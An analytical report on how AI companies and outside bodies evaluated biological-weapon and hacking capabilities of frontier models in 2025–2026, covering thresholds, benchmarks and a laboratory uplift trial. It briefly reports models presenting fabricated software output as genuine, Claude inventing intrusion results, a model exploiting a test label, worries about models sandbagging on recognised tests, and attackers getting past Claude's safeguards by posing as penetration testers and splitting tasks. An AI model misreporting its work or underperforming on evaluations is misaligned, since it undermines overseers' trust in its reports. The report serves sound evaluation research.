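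Outsiders could not assess most of the remaining evaluations, because companies had withheld grading criteria and sometimes did not specify who had done the red-teaming. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed grading scheme for attack plans could help an attacker. Ho and Berg doubted that this explained everything, because publishing the range of possible scores in Anthropic's trial would hardly help anyone build a weapon. They also pointed out that companies have an incentive to test or report too little, because finding a danger creates extra work and delay. Independent testing could correct for this, but outside bodies had published few biology evaluations, had sometimes withheld the models' names, and might not get access before release.

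Companies' tests also differed, so nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic could tell how o4-mini would have done in the planning trial, although Ho and Berg considered the model broadly as capable as Opus 4. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers that July and listed a trial with human participants only for Anthropic.

Ho and Berg then asked how well the evaluations answered sceptics, who doubt that language models can help anyone make a biological weapon. Sceptics stress physical skill, the part of tacit knowledge that people acquire only by doing experiments themselves and that no written test measures. Ho and Berg thought sceptics somewhat overstated its importance, because virologists do not seem to rank it far above other obstacles and not all tacit knowledge is physical. Sceptics also point out that an attacker needs a well-equipped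 laboratory, which is expensive and hard to set up unnoticed. Existing evaluations barely addressed this obstacle, though many people already have access to such laboratories.

Ho and Berg concluded that the evaluations did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They nevertheless thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3 for Opus 4. These positions are consistent because under Anthropic's policy doubt was enough to trigger safeguards, and the evidence was too weak to remove the doubt.

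### OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow

When SecureBio published the VCT in April, OpenAI was already saying its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. On 18 June it warned more firmly, in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), that it expected upcoming models to reach its High level, though o3 was still below it. Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, expected some of o3's successors to reach that level, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI exec warns of growing risk that AI could aid in biological weapons development* (2025).

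On 17 July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which combined a language model with a web browser and the ability to run code so that it could carry out long research tasks. It was the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in biology (Transformer, *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) stated that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. An OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2025) was also unsure, but thought that releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

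OpenAI's main reason for treating ChatGPT agent as High was that small improvements had accumulated. Its earlier models had been on the edge of High, and ChatGPT agent was slightly better. A company that compares each model only with the previous one might never see an improvement large enough to count as crossing the threshold, even after its models had crossed it. This is a good argument for keeping the threshold fixed while models improve, but it cannot establish which model crossed it, and OpenAI did not claim to know.

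The new model's test results were unspectacular. On the 350 virology questions, it did no better than earlier OpenAI models, which all scored above the human average of 40%. On 108 questions about faulty protocols, it did better than the other models but scored below the 42% median of 19 scientists with doctorates. On a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, all the models scored above 63%, the 80th percentile among experts, but none reached 80%, the experts' score when their most common answer to each question counted as the group's answer.

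SecureBio had tested ChatGPT agent for OpenAI, which published SecureBio's findings in the same system card. Eight SecureBio staff used a version that did not refuse dangerous requests. They rated it about equal to o3 on most tasks, but better on tasks that required finding and combining several sources. On ten very difficult questions that required searching the literature, it answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. This comparison somewhat favored the new model, because SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong. On VCT, ChatGPT agent answered the easy questions correctly and failed those that o3 had failed.

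Two SecureBio virologists then spent about ten hours trying to get dangerous help from the model. They found that it could provide background, experimental design and practical advice in response to one request, which gave a malicious user a clearer path to harm. SecureBio also recorded failures, including a case where the model could not install protein-design software, so it wrote substitute programs and presented their output as if it came from the original software.

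OpenAI separately invited seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to use the model for three to five hours each. They thought it could most help graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. They thought a novice would still need practical skills and judgement, but worried about a resourceful novice who kept trying. Some of the model's mistakes could have wasted months of a moderately experienced person's work and thousands of dollars. OpenAI's High level concerns novices, so these opinions support caution but do not show that the model reached it.

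In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, held up the High classification as a model for other developers because OpenAI had acted without definitive evidence. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, it applied the same precaution to the version called gpt-5-thinking and gave the same explanation.

Google DeepMind issued its own warning on 1 August. It had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from earlier in the year, and found it somewhat more useful than a web search because it could gather scattered procedures and fill in gaps. But the model did not consistently get users through the most difficult stages, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5* concluded that it had not reached the Critical Capability Level for biological and similar weapons. The model had set off an early-warning alert only for hacking. The company sets its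 alert thresholds so that a model below one is unlikely to reach the corresponding level before the next regular round of tests.

Google DeepMind ran its full set of tests again for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think because the model, which works through several hypotheses at once, was different enough to warrant them. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported that the model knew enough about some scenarios and stages to reach the alert threshold for weapons. The company needed further study to decide whether the model had reached the Critical Capability Level itself, and it added safeguards in the meantime. The alert came within weeks of the company's assessment that models were unlikely to reach that level before its next regular tests. That assessment may still have been correct, but the safety margin had shrunk quickly.

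Outsiders could not check much of this. Google DeepMind used both internal and external testers, but kept the details of its threat scenarios secret to prevent misuse. Its published evidence was mainly rising multiple-choice scores and experts' descriptions of more detailed answers. The company said the knowledge those multiple-choice questions tested was necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm.

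### What experts had expected

While companies were debating whether their models had crossed a threshold, AI reached one of the warning signs at least five years earlier than most participants in one survey had expected. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. It asked when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT, a harder standard than beating individual virologists. Most participants expected this after 2030, but the institute, working with SecureBio, then found that o3 had already done it by April 2025.

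The participants also estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, deliberately or by accident, in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virology team. The experts gave the 1.5% figure before they knew that a model had reached this milestone, so it shows that they considered the milestone important, but not that they now consider the risk five times higher. Someone who thinks a milestone is many years away may imagine that reaching it early would mean a leap in AI generally. If they then learn that a model passed months ago without such a leap, they may decide that the test was easier than it looked. Finding out how experts see the risk now would require a new estimate from people who know about the result.

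The survey offers firmer support for precautions. The experts' median estimate for a scenario in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if companies protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required synthetic DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. A company can provide only the first of these, so measures such as ASL-3 cannot account for the whole reduction.

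*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, a later study by the Forecasting Research Institute, found that the forecasters had expected language models to help more in a laboratory trial than the trial showed. Together with their earlier underestimate, this suggests that specialists had underrated how well models would answer questions about laboratory work and overrated how much those answers would help a beginner.

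### Who was ahead

SecureBio published the VCT about a month before Anthropic's decision and three months before OpenAI's. The test showed that models could match specialists on practical virology questions, but it did not show that any model had crossed a company's threshold, because it involved no novices. The companies had access to the questions before publication through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Google DeepMind had used them under an earlier name. SecureBio's test and Anthropic's decision pointed the same way partly because Anthropic had used the test.

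Epoch AI publicly agreed with Anthropic a few weeks after the release of Opus 4. Its review came about five weeks before OpenAI's first High rating, and was the closest an outside body came to being ahead of a company. Ho and Berg regarded Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds as similar and o4-mini as roughly as capable as Opus 4. By that reasoning, the doubts that had led Anthropic to act also applied to OpenAI's existing models, yet five days later OpenAI still placed o3 below High. Epoch AI was ahead only by implication, since Ho and Berg did not state that any OpenAI model had reached High.

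SecureBio and OpenAI reported on ChatGPT agent at the same time, and NTI later supported OpenAI's decision to apply safeguards. An outside body could back the safeguards without concluding that the model was dangerous. SecureBio described new abilities that would be useful to an attacker but did not say the model had crossed the threshold, and NTI praised OpenAI for acting before there was proof. OpenAI and Anthropic themselves did not claim to have shown that a novice could succeed with their models' help, and Google DeepMind was still deciding.

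AI Frontiers made a much stronger claim: that publicly available models with a virologist's skills increase biological risk by orders of magnitude, meaning at least a hundredfold. It compared the number of people with such skills, perhaps a few hundred from the top virology programmes, with the far larger number who can use a chatbot. This argument holds only if access to a model that answers like a virologist is nearly as useful to an attacker as being one. The VCT did not test that, and the median expert in the forecasting survey expected a fivefold increase from a similar milestone. AI Frontiers claimed more than the companies did, but it had no experiment showing that novices could turn a model's advice into successful laboratory work.

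## Laboratory trials and newer biology tests after the companies' flags

None of the companies that raised precautionary flags in 2025 had shown that a beginner could do better laboratory work with a model's help. An experiment in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested this from late June to late August that year, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind were still raising their flags.

### Why a trial counts for more than a question test

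SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* sorts the evidence on AI and biological risk into four tiers. The lowest is theoretical arguments, such as those based on the difficulties that past attackers had. The second is tests that a model takes on a computer, from multiple-choice exams to long research tasks. The third is trials that compare people with and without AI in a real laboratory. The highest would be an actual attack or a near miss, though even then investigators might struggle to show that the attacker had needed the AI.

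A question test measures how well a model answers questions worded by an expert, but a beginner may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. A laboratory trial tests for these problems and for the manual skill that sceptics stress, because participants succeed only if their cells survive or their samples pass inspection. Its control group also shows how far participants would have got with the internet alone.

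Trials are expensive, however. SecureBio estimates that a question test costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, while a trial with enough participants costs millions. It expects researchers to repeat such trials perhaps once a year, far less often than companies release models. A trial can also miss a real effect if it is too short or recruits the wrong people, and readers may then take its failure to detect a risk as evidence that there is none.

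Unlike a null result, a positive one stays useful when new models come out, because a more capable successor will probably help novices at least as much.

### What AISI reported in December 2025

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew on two years of tests of more than 30 AI systems. Experts averaged 38% on the institute's open-ended biology questions, and the best models scored up to 60% higher, or about 61%. On questions about failed experiments, experts averaged 44% and the best models scored almost 90% higher, or a little over 80%. In mid-2025, models also beat experts for the first time on questions that combined a photograph with wording a novice might use. Using such questions partly addresses the objection that tests include only experts' questions, though the results still don't show what a novice would do with the answers.

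AISI compared non-experts who used AI models with a group that had only the internet. Both groups wrote protocols, or step-by-step laboratory instructions, for viral recovery, which means producing a virus from its genetic material. The people with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This figure measures written protocols, not completed experiments. AISI itself carried out some protocols in a laboratory to check its scoring system. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that AISI had tested the capability in a real laboratory, which could leave readers thinking that the novices had done the experiments themselves.

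When the odds are 4.7 times as high, the success rate rises by a smaller factor. Suppose 20% of the internet group wrote a feasible protocol, which is odds of one to four. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives about 1.2 to one, or a success rate of 54%, which is 2.7 times as high. AISI did not give the two success rates or the number of participants alongside the figure, but the interval allows a rough estimate of how many people took part. If it is the usual 95% interval and each person wrote one protocol, AISI needed at least about 260 people to get an interval this narrow. That makes the result fairly solid for what it measured.

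AISI had also begun to study novices in the laboratory. It wrote that they "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a language model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The first statement does not measure uplift, because it omits how often novices succeed without a model. The second may only reflect persistence, since people who keep trying ask the model more questions and have more chances to succeed.

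Models did worse when AISI asked them to design plasmids, the small rings of DNA that biologists use to carry genes into cells. They could find the sequences they needed in online databases, even when the instructions did not name them, but they struggled to complete a whole design and sometimes joined the pieces in the wrong order. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports a similar pattern, in which models matched or beat PhD biologists on well-documented technical steps, had mixed results on steps that required creativity, and could not complete the whole process.

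EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) mentioned the plasmid result on 20 October 2026, while covering a speech by the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service. The finding was ten months old by then, and AISI had based it on models released no later than October 2025, so it is not evidence that the models of autumn 2026 have the same weakness.

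### The Active Site trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the results of the Massachusetts experiment on 18 February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Most of them work at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, and one works at METR. The Frontier Model Forum, one of the funders, was consulted on parts of the design but had no authority over it.

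The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The models included Claude Opus 4 and, from 7 August, GPT-5.

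Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus that laboratories use to deliver genes, and measuring RNA. The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was how many people completed the three middle tasks. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

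Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. These data are compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The secondary results were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The difference was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner. It had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked across the last four tasks.

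After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They concluded that mid-2025 models had not substantially increased novices' completion of complex procedures, but had given a modest benefit. That conclusion is fair, though the modest benefit depends on this unplanned analysis, and only the cell-growing task showed a clear difference by itself.

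The trial was less sensitive than its size suggests, because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Even so, the result is very different from AISI's for written protocols. AI multiplied the odds of writing a feasible protocol by 4.7, but the odds of completing the practical tasks were slightly lower with AI (a ratio of 0.78). The participants and exact tasks differed, so the two ratios cannot show how much of a gain on paper is lost in the laboratory, but they do suggest that a large gain can shrink a great deal in practice.

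Lack of manual skill explains only part of this. Experts had expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. Assembling DNA was much harder, and the models contributed to the difficulty for people using them by often giving wrong sequences and recommending the wrong materials. People with AI requested materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to request the right ones.

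The participants also seem to have got less from the models than an expert would have. Four in ten never uploaded an image, although models had become good at interpreting laboratory photographs. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. The AI group's belief that the models were helping them fell between the second and eighth weeks. Heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, which does not support the pattern AISI had seen in its own studies.

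Participants in the trial did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the tasks into one continuous project, as a real attacker would. But an attacker could work longer hours, practise using the models for months, and connect them to specialised software. Hong and colleagues warned against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026

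OpenAI's language about biology became firmer during 2026. In 2025 the company had treated ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 as High only as a precaution. *GPT-5.6*, its system card for three later models, still described OpenAI as "treating" them as High. In November OpenAI presented the rating as a finding, writing that it had "determined" that GPT-6.2 Astra and its companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, met the High threshold (quoted in Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). *GPT-6 Astra the System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on the previous model, had already considered the case for High clear.

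OpenAI has not rated any of these models Critical in biology. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate sets of tests for the two levels, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, shows how far below some of the Critical thresholds the company's best model was:

| Test of GPT-6 Astra | Score | OpenAI's provisional threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting how a virus that infects bacteria will evolve (lower is better) | 13.13 | 9.40 |
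| Identifying which of five designed proteins binds to its target | 0% | 30% |
| Designing DNA that binds certain proteins better than a free design tool's | 11.27% | 90% |

The tests are weak evidence, even though these margins look comfortable. OpenAI was retiring the last two when it published the scores. In the protein test, some earlier versions of the model had worked out from a label in the test software that there was only one right answer. The 0% score is strange, because choosing one protein at random would be right 20% of the time. This may be because GPT-6 Astra was not told how many proteins were right, in which case the score is a poor measure of how much the model knows. In the DNA test, another AI model predicted how well each design would bind, and nobody checked the predictions in a laboratory. OpenAI said the threshold for the remaining test was difficult to set, and it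 had chosen the value partly by surveying 14 outside experts.

For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI added exercises closer to its definition of Critical (quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner, 2026). Sequitur Research tested how much of a multi-week laboratory project the model could carry out by itself in a simulation, using harmless organisms. This test relates to the part of the definition about a model completing the whole process without people. OpenAI said it had no threshold for the test yet, so no score could have triggered a Critical rating automatically.

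OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to look for ideas for new biological threats, using a version of the model without safeguards. They reported that it struggled to combine known concepts into anything creative or novel. However, OpenAI had told them to use short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialised knowledge would. The Critical level concerns what an expert could do with the model, and an expert would guide it much more closely. The exercise is therefore much less reassuring about experts than about amateurs looking for ideas.

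Mowshowitz thought the GPT-6.2 models probably did not deserve a Critical rating in biology, but he was not confident. He worried that the models might recognise tests and deliberately underperform. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives mixed results. The model scored about 61% on SecureBio's virology test, the VCT, three points more than GPT-6 Astra, but did worse than earlier models on questions about molecular biology and on a test of highly specialised knowledge. SecureBio saw no "distinct step change" in the model's biological capabilities. That fits OpenAI's decision to leave the rating at High, although SecureBio did not judge the threshold itself.

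SecureBio gave OpenAI preliminary findings on 30 October and a final report on 13 November, four days before the release, but did not publish its summary until 2 December, 15 days after OpenAI's verdict. SecureBio found that an early version of the model, with the separate biology filters switched off, refused only 2.1% of requests in a test about evading DNA suppliers' checks. In response, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request.

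RAND's Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many biology test questions no longer distinguished between models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real-world risk. A model could therefore improve on those tasks while its average score hardly changes.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are side by side at the top of SecureBio's VCT chart. In September 2026, Anthropic also flagged five cases of real use between December 2025 and August 2026 in which people had used Claude for biological work with potential weapons applications, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic did not claim that these users intended harm. Without evidence of intent, the cases do not count as the near misses in SecureBio's top tier. They also do not show how much Claude helped.

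### Were the flags too early, or the trial too late?

The Active Site trial somewhat supports the view that the companies acted early. It included models that Anthropic and OpenAI had flagged, with the safety classifiers off, and eight weeks of access did not measurably help novices complete the main tasks. If the flags had been claims that these models made beginners much more capable in a laboratory, the trial would be strong evidence against those claims.

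But the companies had claimed only that they could not rule this out, and the trial could not rule it out either, since it would have missed a doubling of the odds nearly two times in three. Hong and colleagues also published almost nine months after Anthropic activated ASL-3, too late to inform that decision. A company that had waited for the results would have released several models without the extra safeguards, and the results would still have left a twofold increase possible. The flags were reasonable precautions even if the models of 2025 gave novices little practical help.

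The opposite objection is that the trial used models that are now obsolete. OpenAI's o3, one of the models available to participants, had scored 43.8% on the VCT. SecureBio later tested an unnamed OpenAI model before its release, and it scored 52%, higher than every human specialist who had taken the test. GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 61%. Better models may also make fewer of the DNA sequence errors that held participants back.

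Higher VCT scores are a weak reason to expect a different result, though. The older o3 already outscored most specialists, and people who could use it still did no better on the trial's main measure, so a score 17 percentage points higher on the same questions may not help much either. More capable models will not necessarily help beginners who don't know what to ask, or who would rather watch a demonstration. Still, the trial cannot rule out that the models of 2026 would help beginners.

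OpenAI's firmer verdict therefore goes beyond the published laboratory evidence. Hong and colleagues measured at most a modest benefit, and SecureBio considered theirs the only laboratory trial so far that was large enough. SecureBio suggests a cheaper alternative to repeating such a trial for every new model. Researchers could identify where a model's advice misled participants, turn those mistakes into test questions, and check whether newer models avoid them. If scores on these questions tracked how much people improved in later trials, companies could use them to estimate how much practical help a model gives before releasing it.

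## Hacking before April 2026: government tests show expert-level results while companies report being below their thresholds

Hacking is easier to test than biology, because a tester can set up a vulnerable computer, have a model attack it and see whether the model gets in. The most common exercise is the capture-the-flag task, in which the model exploits a weakness to find a hidden string of text, the flag. Larger exercises use a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model must chain many steps into a full attack.

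In December 2025, AISI announced that a model had solved hacking tasks meant for experts. OpenAI still rated its best coding model below its High threshold for hacking that month. Google DeepMind had placed Gemini 2.5 Pro below its Critical Capability Levels for hacking in spring 2025, and Anthropic had no threshold for hacking.

### What AISI meant by expert level

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its hacking tasks into four levels, from novice to expert, by the skill and experience a person would need. An apprentice-level task requires less than a year of experience, and an expert-level task typically requires more than ten. Models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks in late 2023 and just over 10% in early 2024. By the time AISI published its trends report, the best models averaged 50%. During 2025, AISI tested the first model that could complete at least one expert-level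 task.

The best models were therefore solving an occasional task meant for someone with ten years' experience while failing half the time on tasks meant for someone in their first year. Such a record would be rare for a person but is less unusual for a language model, which may complete tasks that take people years to learn and fail at ones they do quickly. "Expert-level" describes how hard a task is for people, so completing one such task does not show that a model has an expert's general ability.

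The results from AISI's cyber range were less alarming. The range contained nine flags, and AISI published results for the first three, testing each flag separately. Models were getting better at finding the easiest of the three, but they seldom found the other two. A real attacker would also have to get through the stages in sequence, which is harder than attempting each one separately.

### How fast the tasks were getting longer

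AISI also borrowed METR's method of measuring time horizons. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each of its shorter, self-contained hacking tasks. It timed people on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. It then uses each model's success rates on the tasks to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. It fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date to estimate how long the time horizon takes to double.

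The horizon at 50% reliability rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025. In November 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the horizon was doubling about every eight months. It called this an upper bound, so the true doubling time was probably shorter. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when companies began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. AISI explains the revision in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

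AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 16-minute tasks 80% of the time. If the best models started from there, after a year they would reach tasks of about 45 minutes with a doubling time of eight months, or about 94 minutes with a doubling time of 4.7 months.

The revision does not necessarily mean that progress sped up between November and February. The later estimate covers only the period since late 2024, whereas the trend AISI published in December went back to early 2023, so slower early progress may have lengthened the first doubling time. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, found the same pattern in tests involving ten security professionals. It estimated a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. For software tasks, AISI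 calculated from METR's data that the horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. All three estimates use METR's method and cover many of the same models, so they are not fully independent, but they make it unlikely that AISI's faster figure came from a quirk of its own tasks.

AISI's estimate did not depend heavily on any one model either, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model was left out. A bigger limitation is that the tasks test skills such as exploiting websites and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), which are only some of the skills a real attack requires. AISI also capped the amount of text a model could process on each task, which kept the results comparable over time but understated what the newest models could do. The trend is good evidence that models were improving quickly at this kind of exercise, but it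 can't be used to predict when a model will cross a company's threshold.

### Google DeepMind's alert and OpenAI's verdicts in 2025

By 9 May 2025, seven months before AISI's report, Google DeepMind had announced that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the early-warning alert for a level then called Cyber Uplift Level 1. A model reached the level itself if it could cut the cost of high-impact attacks, such as stealing sensitive data from an organisation with strong security, at least tenfold compared with the AI technology of 2024. Google judged in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that the model was below this level, but that a revised version might reach it within a few months. It planned to test more often and sped up its work on safeguards.

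The March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which triggered the alert, had solved 4 of 12 hard challenges on a new benchmark covering reconnaissance, building hacking tools, using them and staying hidden. Google defined "hard" as the level of an experienced cybersecurity professional. On an older set of capture-the-flag tasks, the model solved 1 of the 13 hardest. Google DeepMind concluded that the model was still short of the threshold. It regarded the hard challenges as the ones that resembled real attacks, and the model had failed most of them. In December, AISI would announce much the same result, a model solving some tasks meant for experienced people.

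A later model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also reached the alert threshold but did not make the predicted crossing to the Critical Capability Level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary by a service that tracks changes in companies' documents. Google DeepMind had revised its framework in the meantime, so the two models may not have been judged by the same definition.

OpenAI placed GPT-5 below its High threshold in August 2025. The model did about as well as the older o3 on capture-the-flag tasks and could not solve any of OpenAI's cyber range scenarios unaided. Within days, *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) reported that XBOW's automated hacking product broke into nearly twice as many real targets with GPT-5 as with earlier models, a sign that OpenAI's test set-up had not brought out the model's full ability.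 XBOW sells the product, so it had an interest in the result.

OpenAI reported in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that scores on capture-the-flag tasks had risen from 27% for GPT-5 to 76% in November for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for long programming tasks. The company still judged the new model to be below its High threshold, but predicted in the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), dated 18 November, that models would cross the threshold "in the near future". In December, OpenAI also judged GPT-5.2-Codex to be below High and repeated the prediction.

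The score nearly tripled in three months, but OpenAI's verdict stayed the same because it did not consider these tasks enough. It had studied past hacking incidents that caused severe harm and found that each required attackers to discover advanced ways into a system, carry out an attack from start to finish, and work consistently enough to do damage at scale or avoid detection. OpenAI tested the first skill with capture-the-flag tasks, the second with a cyber range, and the third with CVE-Bench, a public set of real flaws in web applications. Passing all three tests was necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, and GPT-5.2-Codex was not consistent enough.

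### OpenAI's first High rating

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in hacking. It did so as a precaution, as it had in biology. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold but could no longer rule this out, because the model had passed all three tests. Chief executive Sam Altman was less careful, writing on X that it was the company's first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity, Fortune (2026) reported.

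Scores on the three tests did not improve equally. The capture-the-flag score was the same as GPT-5.2-Codex's, while the CVE-Bench score rose from 87% to 90%. OpenAI ran 34 CVE-Bench challenges three times each, for 102 attempts, so the gain amounts to about three more successes, which could easily be chance. If OpenAI judged consistency mainly on CVE-Bench, a very small difference separated a model below High from one that it treated as High.

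The change was clearer on the cyber range, where GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex had solved 8. In one of the new scenarios, the model had to notice that a server was running a modified program, find a copy of it, work out its weakness and use that to take control of the server. Earlier models had managed this only when OpenAI told them which memory addresses to use, but GPT-5.3-Codex did it without that help.

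But OpenAI counted a scenario as solved if the model succeeded in any one of 16 attempts. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would have about a 56% chance of solving the scenario (1 − 0.95^16). The range therefore shows what a model can do at least occasionally, but shows little about how reliably it can do it. Most of the scenarios also had no active defences, and GPT-5.3-Codex failed the one built around evading software that watches for intruders, although OpenAI's definition of High refers to attacks on "reasonably hardened targets".

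Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, examined a nearly finished version for OpenAI. Its results appeared in the same system card:

| Irregular's challenges | GPT-5.3-Codex (treated as High) | GPT-5.2-Codex (below High) | GPT-5.2 Thinking (below High) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on simulated networks | 86% | 68% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 72% | 75% | 80% |
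| Evading detection | 53% | 52% | 53% |

GPT-5.3-Codex did no better on any of these than GPT-5.2 Thinking, a general-purpose model that OpenAI had left below High. The comparison is imperfect because Irregular ran the new model in OpenAI's coding tool and the older one in its own software. Irregular also tried GPT-5.3-Codex on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks in which the model must plan, choose between branches and recover from errors. It solved none of them. OpenAI treated the model as High even though Irregular's tests gave less reason to do so than OpenAI's did.

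A month later, OpenAI extended the same precautions from a model built for programmers to a general-purpose model, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

### Anthropic and the espionage campaign

Anthropic had no hacking threshold. This was consistent with the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), which says that every member company, including Anthropic, had published a framework naming advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The forum acknowledged that setting and testing thresholds for these threats can be difficult. Anthropic relied heavily on monitoring how people used its models. A team there investigated misuse, banned accounts and helped improve the filters that detect hacking.

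In mid-September 2025, that team noticed an operation that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published on 13 November, describes how the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, which some news outlets misreported as 30 breaches.

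The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing their clients' defences. They split the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude then searched the targets' networks for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to an attack. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

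Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. The company also said that Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check everything it reported. Anthropic saw this as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Much of the dispute that followed was about the 80–90% figure. Jacob Klein, who led the investigating team, said the hardest part had been building the software that directed Claude, and that people had built it. Claude also had to wait for human review at several points, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The figure covers work done while the attack was running. Including the work of building the software would lower it, but by less as the campaign grew, because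 the attackers could reuse the software against each new target.

Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, found the figure hard to accept and thought that existing scripts could have achieved similar efficiency. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, agreed that the attacks were trivial but worried that the AI had largely coordinated them. Live Science quoted both in *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*.

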